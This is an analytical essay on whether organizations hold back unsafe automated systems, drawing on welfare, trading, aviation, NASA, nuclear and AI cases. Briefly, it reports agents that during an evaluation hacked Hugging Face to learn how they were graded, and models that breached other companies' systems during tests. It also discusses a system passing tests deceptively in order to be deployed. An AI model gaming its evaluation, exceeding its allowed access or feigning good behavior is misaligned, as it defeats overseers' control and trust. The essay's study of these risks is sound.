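# The historical record of automated systems given high-stakes authority without safeguards

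## The claim that unsafe systems will not be deployed, and how past cases can test it

The claim is that organizations give an automated system control over something important only when they have good reason to think it safe. If this is true, an unsafe system can do little harm, because nobody will give it the power to do any. A flawed program hurts no one if it never leaves the laboratory, or if somebody reads its output and throws it away.

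The claim that unsafe systems will not be deployed comes up most often as a reply to people who fear that capable AI systems will cause a disaster. It is a claim about how organizations behave, so past cases can test it. For decades, organizations have let computers raise debts against welfare recipients, trade shares, set radiation doses, push down the noses of airliners and select targets for missiles. In each of these fields, someone decided how much the computer could do unsupervised, and the results are on record.

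People who accept the claim believe that builders and users withhold power from systems that nobody has shown to be safe (the restraint view). Others believe that money, speed, politics and rivalry often lead organizations to grant that power before anyone has shown the systems to be safe (the pressure view).

### Three versions of the claim

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the claim in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), which criticized the story of an AI that is given the goal of making paper clips and turns all reachable matter into them. Pinker argued that the story requires people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker added that the danger of such a machine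 is "exactly why no one would ever implement" it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said much the same in 2023, according to TechSpot.

Taken literally, the claim that unsafe systems will not be deployed means only that nobody *knowingly* deploys a dangerous system. This knowledge version is the easiest to defend, since it allows for any amount of harm done in ignorance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) grants that many incentives favor safety. His example is that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, we would expect to see people not flying, rather than people dying in crashes all the time. To explain why someone might still deploy an unsafe system, Carlsmith separates what the decision-makers believe about the system from the harms and benefits they take into account. They may deploy a dangerous system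 because their tests misled them. They may also suspect trouble and go ahead anyway, for profit, to keep up with a competitor, or because they expect to contain the damage.

Only cases in which people suspected trouble and went ahead count against the knowledge version of the claim, which says that people will not deploy a system they know is unsafe. Awareness of some risk is not enough, because every car maker knows that its cars will kill somebody. People must have known about a particular defect, warning or failed check and left it alone. Organizations also do not know things the way a person does. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. Whether "NASA knew" depends on whose knowledge counts. The fairest test is probably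 whether the warning reached someone with the power to stop the deployment.

The testing version of the claim is stronger, holding that organizations test a system in proportion to the stakes and so should rarely be unaware of a serious danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before it gets to make consequential decisions. A robot that ignored traffic laws when sent to buy paper clips, for example, would never advance to anything bigger. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". A failure that serious testing missed would not count against their claim, but giving a system a great deal of power after little testing would, especially if someone skipped a cheap, adequate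 test to save time.

Some cases will fall between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" what a doctor had already spotted. Epic did test the tool, but whether it tested in proportion to the stakes is debatable.

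The remaining version of the claim is that organizations sometimes deploy unsafe systems but notice and repair the mistake before it grows large. This correction version can hold even if the other two fail. Evidence against it would be a system that went on doing harm long after the first complaints, or one that did enormous harm before anybody could react. Carlsmith expects early, fairly weak AI systems to produce "warning shots", visible misbehavior that people can still correct, but doubts that these will be enough. People may notice a problem without solving it, or repair the symptom and leave the cause. Some organizations will also continue despite knowing about the problem, because they accept more risk than others do.

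A case may test only some versions of the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so a battlefield failure does not refute their version, though it bears on the broader claim that no one would ever deploy an unsafe system.

### Authority, and who grants it

All three versions of the claim depend on how much authority a system has, meaning what it can do to people, money or machinery without a person deciding the individual case. Authority is easy to confuse with capability. Even a spreadsheet formula has a lot of authority if its results go straight out as demands for payment, and a very capable chatbot has none if nobody acts on its answers.

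An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval before starting. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this distinction to AI agents (AI models that take actions with tools, such as running code or changing files, over many steps) at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-step scales. The ability rating sets only the maximum permission an agent can have. Permission runs from "hands on", where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, to "mind off", where people set policies and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them. The appropriate level depends heavily on whether someone can undo the agent's actions. A change to stored program code is reversible, while a command to a chemical plant may not be. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy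 for AI Agents*, similarly treat autonomy as a design decision. They hold an agent's abilities and the user's request fixed and vary only how much the user takes part.

Whether a system has been deployed is less clear when it advises and a person decides. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee lists several degrees of automation: a computer may make an administrative decision, recommend one, guide an official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the fact-finding. A system that only recommends has no formal authority, but it has a great deal in practice if the official accepts every recommendation. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it has real-world influence, even if that influence runs through people who follow its instructions.

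The builder, which designs or trains a system, and the deployer, which puts it to work, can each exercise restraint. Epic built the sepsis tool and hospitals deployed it, whereas a trading firm that writes its own software is both builder and deployer. The EU's AI Act has close equivalents. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The division matters because a builder may know of a weakness that the deployer never hears about, and a deployer may use the product for something the builder never tested.

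### Five kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that limits the harm of a wrong output, even if it doesn't make the output right. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) starts from the observation that most risk frameworks try to lower the probability that a model fails, while in many notorious incidents the harm came from failures that took effect automatically, with too few controls between the output and its effects. An inaccurate system may do little harm if its safeguards are good, and even an accurate one can do serious harm in a rare failure if it has none.

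The most familiar safeguard is testing before use. A learner has to pass a driving test before driving alone. Another safeguard is a cap, which limits the loss if something goes wrong. A daily withdrawal limit restricts how much cash a thief can take with a stolen bank card. Computer security uses a similar limit called least privilege, which means giving a program access only to what its task requires.

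In human review, a person examines an output and can reject it before it takes effect, as a pharmacist does with a doctor's prescription. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of advanced AI, groups the pharmacist with the peer reviewer and the airline captain as people with something to lose, placed at a defined point in a process. It also acknowledges that reviewers have let fraud through and that, in the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, a captain did not listen to the co-pilot. People who review machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are on the optimistic side, warn that a person who must approve every action will often do so without scrutiny.

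An alarm and stop control acts while the system is running. An overloaded lift, for example, sounds a buzzer and does not move. The alarm and the stop are each little use alone, because people need to know that something is wrong and be able to stop the machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers both this kind of control and human review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes the article as saying that the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to interpret its outputs, watch for their own automation bias, override a decision, and halt the system in a safe state.

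The last safeguard is appeal, as when a driver contests a parking fine. It works only after the decision, and it leaves the work to the person harmed by the error. It also fails if that person never learns that a machine made the decision, or why. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income calculations to raise debts against welfare recipients. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* recounts that a royal commission later recommended a clear path for people to seek review of automated decisions.

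A safeguard can be "missing" in several ways, and some count more strongly against the restraint view than others. Sometimes nobody ever installed one. This may be due to ignorance, which would count against the testing version of that view but not the knowledge version.

Removing a safeguard is worse than omitting one, because somebody had already seen the need for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from older disasters, gives two examples from outside AI. Under Cold War pressure to return the submarine USS *Scorpion* to service faster, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul, and the submarine was later lost. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two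 and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

Other safeguards exist only on paper. A safety review may follow a formal process but have no power to delay a launch, or an operator may sit beside the machine without the information or time to step in. Kroll and colleagues place the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving crash close to this category, and they use the term "symbolic compliance" for firms that adopt the appearance of safety without changing what they do. Paper safeguards are the hardest to assess because they look exactly like real restraint until something fails.

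### Six questions for each case

Failures in welfare offices, stock exchanges and hospitals do not resemble one another much on the surface. The same six questions make them comparable.

1. What could the system do alone? The answer should describe practice. A rule that an official must sign each decision says little if the official signs hundreds an hour.
2. What was at stake? Money, liberty and life differ, and so do harms that someone can reverse and harms that nobody can.
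3. Which safeguards were missing, and was each one absent from the start, removed, or present only on paper?
4. What did people know beforehand? Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were generally well known and that organizations failed to act on them. Hindsight flatters this argument a little. Investigators find the memo that predicted the accident and have no reason to look for all the memos that predicted accidents which never came.
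5. Who paid for the errors? An externalized cost is harm that falls on someone other than the organization that chose to run the system. If caution follows self-interest, it should be weakest where other people pay.
6. How long did the system run before someone stopped it? Calendar time can mislead here. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, while a slow system might need years to do comparable damage, so the useful comparison is between the time it took to stop the system and the time it took the harm to pile up.

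The question about prior knowledge is mainly relevant to the knowledge version of the claim, the questions about stakes and missing safeguards to the testing version, and the question about duration to the correction version. The question of who bore the losses instead helps explain why restraint held or failed, and so helps readers judge whether to expect the same elsewhere.

### Why simple programs belong in the record

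Several of the best-documented failures involve programs that no one would now call intelligent. Robodebt averaged a person's annual income into fortnights and looked for mismatches. Such a program would not count as AI under the AI Act, since according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 12* the definition should exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A reader might reasonably ask what we can learn about advanced AI from such a program.

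Older automated systems can teach us very little about AI technology, but the claim under test is about what organizations do when they have a system of doubtful safety and a reason to use it. Even when the program is simple, someone has to decide whether to test it, whether to keep a person in the process, and whether to listen to complaints. The Parliament of Australia committee observed that automated decision-making is older than AI and raises many of the same concerns about error, transparency and accountability. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* accepts that Robodebt was not AI but still treats it as a cautionary tale. Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that AI safety is as much a social and organizational matter as safety in any older complex system, whatever the components are.

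Simple programs even have an advantage as evidence, because an organization that deployed a bad one cannot easily claim that it was too hard to understand to test. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input every time, so anyone can check it by hand on a few dozen files. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission calling the Robodebt system "extremely rigid", since its rules, once coded, stayed in place until a person changed them.

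That advantage may also limit the comparison. A generative AI model can give different answers to the same input, and good behavior in tests does not show how it will behave on every later input. Carlsmith raises the further possibility that a capable system might behave well in tests in order to get deployed, which an income-averaging formula cannot do. These differences suggest that unsafe AI is harder to keep out of use than the older systems were. But caution tends to grow with the stakes, and a company that believes it is building something dangerous may take far more care than a welfare department took with a formula. The old cases are direct evidence about the organizations involved, but they are evidence about an AI company only to the extent that it faces similar pressures and checks.

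## The case that organizations hold dangerous systems back

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, Yann LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. According to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), this did not worry him because people could always turn the machines off, and he added that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

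LeCun compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he argued that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that airliners became as safe as they are through decades of fine-tuning. He said it takes real expertise to design a turbojet that doesn't blow up, though anyone can imagine hundreds of ways one might.

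LeCun makes two claims that don't fit together perfectly. One is that people refuse to build or use a machine they know is unsafe, and the other is that people make machines safe by refining them over many years. Airlines carried passengers throughout those years, and TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that the trial and error had killed thousands of them. The history of the jet shows that builders test a machine before it carries paying passengers and then fix what goes wrong, not that people keep it out of service until it is safe. It also shows that a failure usually destroys one aircraft at a time. That may be enough for LeCun's argument, as long as AI failures stay about as small as a plane crash.

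### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

LeCun mostly asserts that people will hold dangerous systems back, while Narayanan and Kapoor try to explain why they would. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path from the laboratory to everyday life into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or organization decides to use a product, and diffusion happens as its use spreads more widely.

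The division matters because an invention alone has no authority over anyone. A company has to build a product, a bank or hospital has to choose it, and the staff have to rearrange their work around it. Someone can refuse or delay at every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. For example, a bank's rule that two employees must approve a large transfer stays in place until people at the bank change it, however capable the model becomes.

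Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that organizations hold back comes from a list they compiled for an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*. It covers about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, including predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression, which weights a few hand-picked factors and adds them up. More complex methods were rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the design behind today's large language models. They write that adoption in these fields runs decades behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason.

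Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the risk complex models pose to organizations with Epic's sepsis tool, which relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Someone would probably have noticed this flaw in a formula with six hand-picked inputs, but such errors are easy to miss when a model can draw on almost anything in a patient's file. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that methods for catching them are not yet good enough. A hospital manager who knows about this case has a sensible reason to prefer the simple formula.

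This is good evidence that organizations avoid complicated methods, but weaker evidence that they withhold authority. The applications on the list had spread widely, and organizations used most of them for decisions with serious consequences. A simple formula can still be wrong, as Robodebt's was. Slow adoption also has causes other than caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the benefits of electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. They say more research on the reasons for such delays would help. Hospitals also adopted the sepsis tool before its failure came to light.

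Organizations can also learn whether a system is safe by expanding its authority gradually, as in the example of the robot sent to buy paper clips. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers expected only a few turns, and Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither product had much authority, so this careless testing is what one would expect if organizations test in proportion to the stakes.

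Expanding a system's authority gradually works only if low-stakes use reveals the weaknesses that would matter in high-stakes use. A system that behaved well only while people were checking would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important engineering problem, but no more than that. Developers already look for deception in safety evaluations of powerful models, they can examine a system's internals, and other defenses remain if they miss something.

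Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". An online shop whose AI sends out the wrong orders has to pay for the returns and loses customers. Companies will be tempted to let AI do whole jobs from start to finish, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to hold back because errors would then be harder to see and correct.

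People who make this case do not expect companies to have a person approve every action. A firm that tried this would lose much of the benefit of automation, and they think it would end up either approving everything automatically or losing to a less safe competitor. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. But if one kind of caution can make a firm lose to competitors, other kinds presumably can too, which is a problem for their argument.

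The argument relies on regulation as well as companies' good sense. Regulators often enforce the limits, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill any gaps the market leaves.

### Safety through accidents

In a more hopeful form of the correction version of the claim, a field becomes safe through its early failures. Early systems have little authority, so their failures are small, and each failure prompts someone to add a safeguard before that system or a similar one gets more authority. LeCun's airliners are one example. Narayanan and Kapoor mention another, the curbs on automated trading that followed the 2010 flash crash.

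In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition to better computer security was neither smooth nor painless, and that attackers had the upper hand for a time.

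People can learn from an accident only if they notice the harm and trace it to the system, those who can demand a change care, and the damage is small enough to leave time for a second attempt. A plane crash meets these conditions almost perfectly, but hardly any of them hold when a welfare recipient quietly pays a false debt generated by a computer.

### The exceptions they allow

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety. Their examples include steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation. In each industry, companies could leave workers or customers to bear the cost of poor safety, and customers could not easily tell a safe product from a dangerous one. They think this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear the cost themselves. They think the incentives already work for self-driving cars,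 because the more careful firms have done better.

Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of a field where the incentives have not worked. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and people blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on such algorithms more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor say social media differs from transport because it is fairly easy to tell after a car crash whether the product failed, while researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. Cars were once similar, since in their early decades people did not think of safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

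They exclude military AI, but they also worry about a company so large that its failure would bring down much of society. It would then be little comfort that careless companies eventually go out of business. They propose preventing that concentration of power.

### What they have said since

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people, disputes this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may hold meetings for months before it buys a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

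Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point, but they say such figures combine very different uses. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to prevent widespread recklessness. These numbers are old now, and the two sides are partly counting different things. Neither survey figure separates doctors who think over a chatbot's second opinion, which gives it no authority, from doctors who always do what it recommends, which gives it a lot.

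The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects on jobs would be slow but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their case for safety from misuse therefore depends on whether new AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience (society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it), rather than on slow adoption. They prefer building resilience to restricting who can obtain powerful AI, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. But they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have done little about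 it.

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a larger concession in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that known methods of control would have prevented this, that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong before widespread deployment. The incident damages their original argument more than a failed product would have, because they had located the danger at the point of adoption, when a cautious customer can refuse a system. OpenAI was still testing these agents, so no customer had the chance to refuse them.

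Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that the incidents also support their expectation that dangers will show themselves gradually. The agents' behavior became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That supports the correction version of the claim, provided companies now change what they do. By November their confidence in institutions had become more qualified too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform.

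### What the record should look like

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological. They and LeCun make a stronger claim about how organizations behave, which past cases could disprove. If the restraint view is right, most of the following should be true.

- Organizations gave a system more authority in steps, after it had done well where less was at stake. A system that went almost untested into decisions about thousands of people would count against this.
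- Organizations took more care when they stood to lose their own money. A firm that skipped a cheap test of software capable of ruining it would be worse for the restraint view than a government department that skipped the same test, because the firm had every reason to be careful.
- Where a regulator could withhold approval, dangerous defects came out before people died of them.
- When a clear warning reached someone with the power to stop the system, that person stopped it or reduced what it could do.
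- After a failure that people could plainly trace to the system, safeguards followed, stayed in place and spread to other organizations with similar systems. The same failure should not keep happening in new places.

A welfare scandal in which the harm fell on the recipients arguably doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the restraint view, just as a military failure doesn't, because their version makes exceptions for such cases. Both count against LeCun's version, which has no exceptions. But armies and welfare agencies have a great deal of power over people, so if nearly all the bad cases came from the excepted fields, the restraint view would be right about ordinary business but not very reassuring about anything else.

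## The case that pressure overrides caution

The pressure view can hold even if the people involved aren't reckless. In section 5 of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith accepts much of what the restraint view claims about incentives. Engineers who can't teach a housecleaning robot what its owners want will probably have trouble selling it, so we shouldn't expect lots of these robots to kill people's cats. Failures also bring lawsuits, regulation and canceled orders, as Boeing learned from its 737 MAX. And anyone who helps make a doomsday virus has a strong personal reason to keep it contained.

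Carlsmith treats the decision to deploy a dangerous AI system as a rough calculation of risk and benefit. How well the decision-makers judge the danger depends on how hard they looked for problems, how closely their tests resemble real use, and whether people in the field have seen the problem before. They then weigh the danger against the gains, which may include profit, power, prestige, a cure for a disease or the thrill of a discovery. Some gains arrive even if the system is unsafe, as when a company earns money for years from a product before its flaw appears.

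### Why a careful organization might still go ahead

The losses count in this calculation only if the decision-makers bear them or care about those who do. Suppose a system would earn a company $10 million but has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $200 million. The company's expected loss is $2 million, so deploying the system looks profitable, but the total expected loss is $50 million. This can happen even if nobody at the company is mistaken about anything. Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions, where emitters suffer little of the harm they cause.

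Competition can make matters worse because time spent on safety can't be used to make a system more capable. A company that would have tested for another six months may stop early if it expects a rival to launch first. The rival then has a reason to cut its own testing, which puts more pressure on the first company. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first, but we do not see them race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum level of safety.

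The number of organizations matters too. Even if each is unlikely to be careless, the chance that at least one will be grows with their number. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction. If ten laboratories have similar systems and disagree about how safe they are, the most optimistic one will probably deploy first. This matters less if safety is easy enough that nearly everyone achieves it.

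Carlsmith expects even very incautious people to test a system extensively, so these pressures would not get an obviously broken one into use. He worries more about systems that do well in the tests. He illustrates this with a breed of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be much smarter than people. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment, though they would seize power if they got a good opportunity. Once a pandemic breaks out, or a rival starts using them, it becomes very hard to leave them in the laboratory. The chimpanzees would pass the early tests that Narayanan and Kapoor's robot, which ignores traffic laws, would fail.

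### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Carlsmith mostly analyzes the decision to deploy. Sociologists have studied what happens after it, in organizations that run dangerous technology every day.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made the situation worse by following their training, and over half of the core melted.

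Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces some accidents to two properties of the systems in which they occur. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before people can work out the problem, because there is no slack and no other way to do the job. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow considers an accident there rare but eventually inevitable. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

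Strictly speaking, this part of the theory is not about pressure. In the purest case, nobody did anything seriously wrong. It is a problem for the version of the restraint view that relies on testing, because people cannot test for an interaction they have not imagined.

Perrow uses pressure to explain the far more common preventable accidents, among which the entry lists Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In his account, managers push for output, investigators blame the operators rather than the design, and the public bears the losses. In one of his examples, a large reinsurance company found that it made more money by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It cut back its property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to sign up overly risky properties. The company profited, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

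Luck can hide this kind of danger for a long time. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a similar disaster because other necessary conditions were missing, such as the right wind and people living nearby who get no warning. Perrow suspects that the difficulty of killing thousands of people at once is one reason elites keep building risky plants.

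### How a warning sign becomes normal

NASA also grew less cautious after a run of lucky flights. Before the *Challenger* disaster, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about the cold before *Challenger*'s last launch but did not have enough data to persuade their managers.

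In 2003 a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off on every earlier mission. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a similar piece, doubted that foam was the cause, and said "We were comfortable with it."

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, calls this process the normalization of deviance. Her chapter *System Effects* explains why each decision to fly made sense to the people who made it. Something unexpected happened on every mission, so one more anomaly was not alarming. A better flight often followed a bad one, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. After enough repetitions, the usual damage seemed to show that the shuttle was working as predicted.

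NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but it would not delay the schedule to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. This claim is narrower than the claim that pressure overrides caution, and probably more accurate. The formal reviews did not help much, because senior reviewers relied on analysis by the same project engineers whose judgment they were supposed to check.

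In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes the launch as a disastrous mistake, rejecting the usual story of misconduct. A defender of the knowledge version could therefore say that NASA never launched a shuttle it believed to be unsafe. But the schedule helped form NASA's belief that the shuttle was safe, by leaving no time for the studies that might have overturned it, so the knowledge version can be true of an organization like this without protecting anyone.

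The evidence is weaker for the claim that organizations correct themselves after an accident. After *Challenger*, NASA set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority that a presidential commission had recommended, and the safety offices at its individual centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Political and budget decisions in Washington undid other improvements. Vaughan finds nearly the same organizational causes behind *Challenger* and the loss of *Columbia* 17 years later.

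### High-reliability theory and Sagan's test

A rival school of researchers believes that organizations can run even extremely hazardous technology very safely if they design and manage it well. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes a description of this "high reliability theory" as the optimistic alternative to Perrow's. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists recommendations that include backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger to act at once, constant training, and learning from near misses.

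The best argument for this school is that inevitable accidents can still be rare. If good management can reduce serious accidents from one a year to one a century, Perrow's theory may still be true, but it matters much less. Aviation suggests that such improvements are possible. Perrow concedes that commercial flight has become about as safe as anything risky can be, and that separation rules and narrow air routes made air traffic less tightly coupled. The start of the year 2000 was also reassuring, because after extensive repairs the date bug caused only isolated computer failures instead of the chain of failures many people had feared.

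The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This case should have favored high-reliability theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and an obvious reason to be careful. Sagan found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. *Limits of safety*, a conference paper on the research, describes three causes. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, as when two pumps run off the same power line. Failures spread quickly from one system to another. Members of the organization also have their own narrow interests, which limit what they learn from near accidents.

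Believers in high reliability point out that none of the close calls led to catastrophe, and that no nuclear weapon has exploded in a populated area since 1945. UNIDIR warns against taking comfort from such a record, using the example of the Thanksgiving turkey, which gains more evidence of the farmer's kindness every day until it is killed. Sagan's archives can't show how much of the good record is due to management and how much to luck. A more basic problem for the restraint view is that high-reliability theory shows what organizations *can* do, but not that they will keep paying for training, backups and permission to stop work when their competitors don't.

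### The comparison with AI

80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a 2026 guide from a career-advice organization, warns that society could become complacent about minor misbehavior by AI models because it does no great harm. This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA. The guide builds on Carlsmith's analysis and adds that a company may race because it thinks its rival's plans are more dangerous than its own, so even sincere concern for safety can accelerate the race. It also mentions AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic that breached other companies' systems during tests. Those incidents are better evidence of carelessness than of pressure, since a laboratory can fail to contain a model even when it has no rivals.

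*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that organizations have already given AI access to consequential decisions. Its main example is the US military, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude, so the objection is weaker than it seems. The reply also argues that AI may be too different from electricity for us to learn much by comparing it with past technology. If so, past disasters are also weaker evidence about AI.

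Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s, yet more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse. Carlsmith admits that harm from AI might be more direct, faster and easier to trace, which would make it easier to correct. He also gives examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents contributed to a turn away from nuclear power in the United States, nuclear weapons have spread less than one might have predicted in 1950, and people have held back from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

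### When the disaster would reach the deployers

People who emit carbon suffer little from their own emissions, but an AI system that escaped human control might kill the people who deployed it along with everyone else. Even an executive who cared only about money would want to avoid that. So past cases in which the mistake harmed welfare recipients or passengers may be weak evidence of how people behave when their own lives are at stake.

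Carlsmith replies that any single deployment may add very little to the danger, so each can look worth the risk to the people who choose it, though many together lead to catastrophe. Some people also knowingly accept a chance of death for power, military victory, an ideology or a scientific discovery, especially if the chance seems small.

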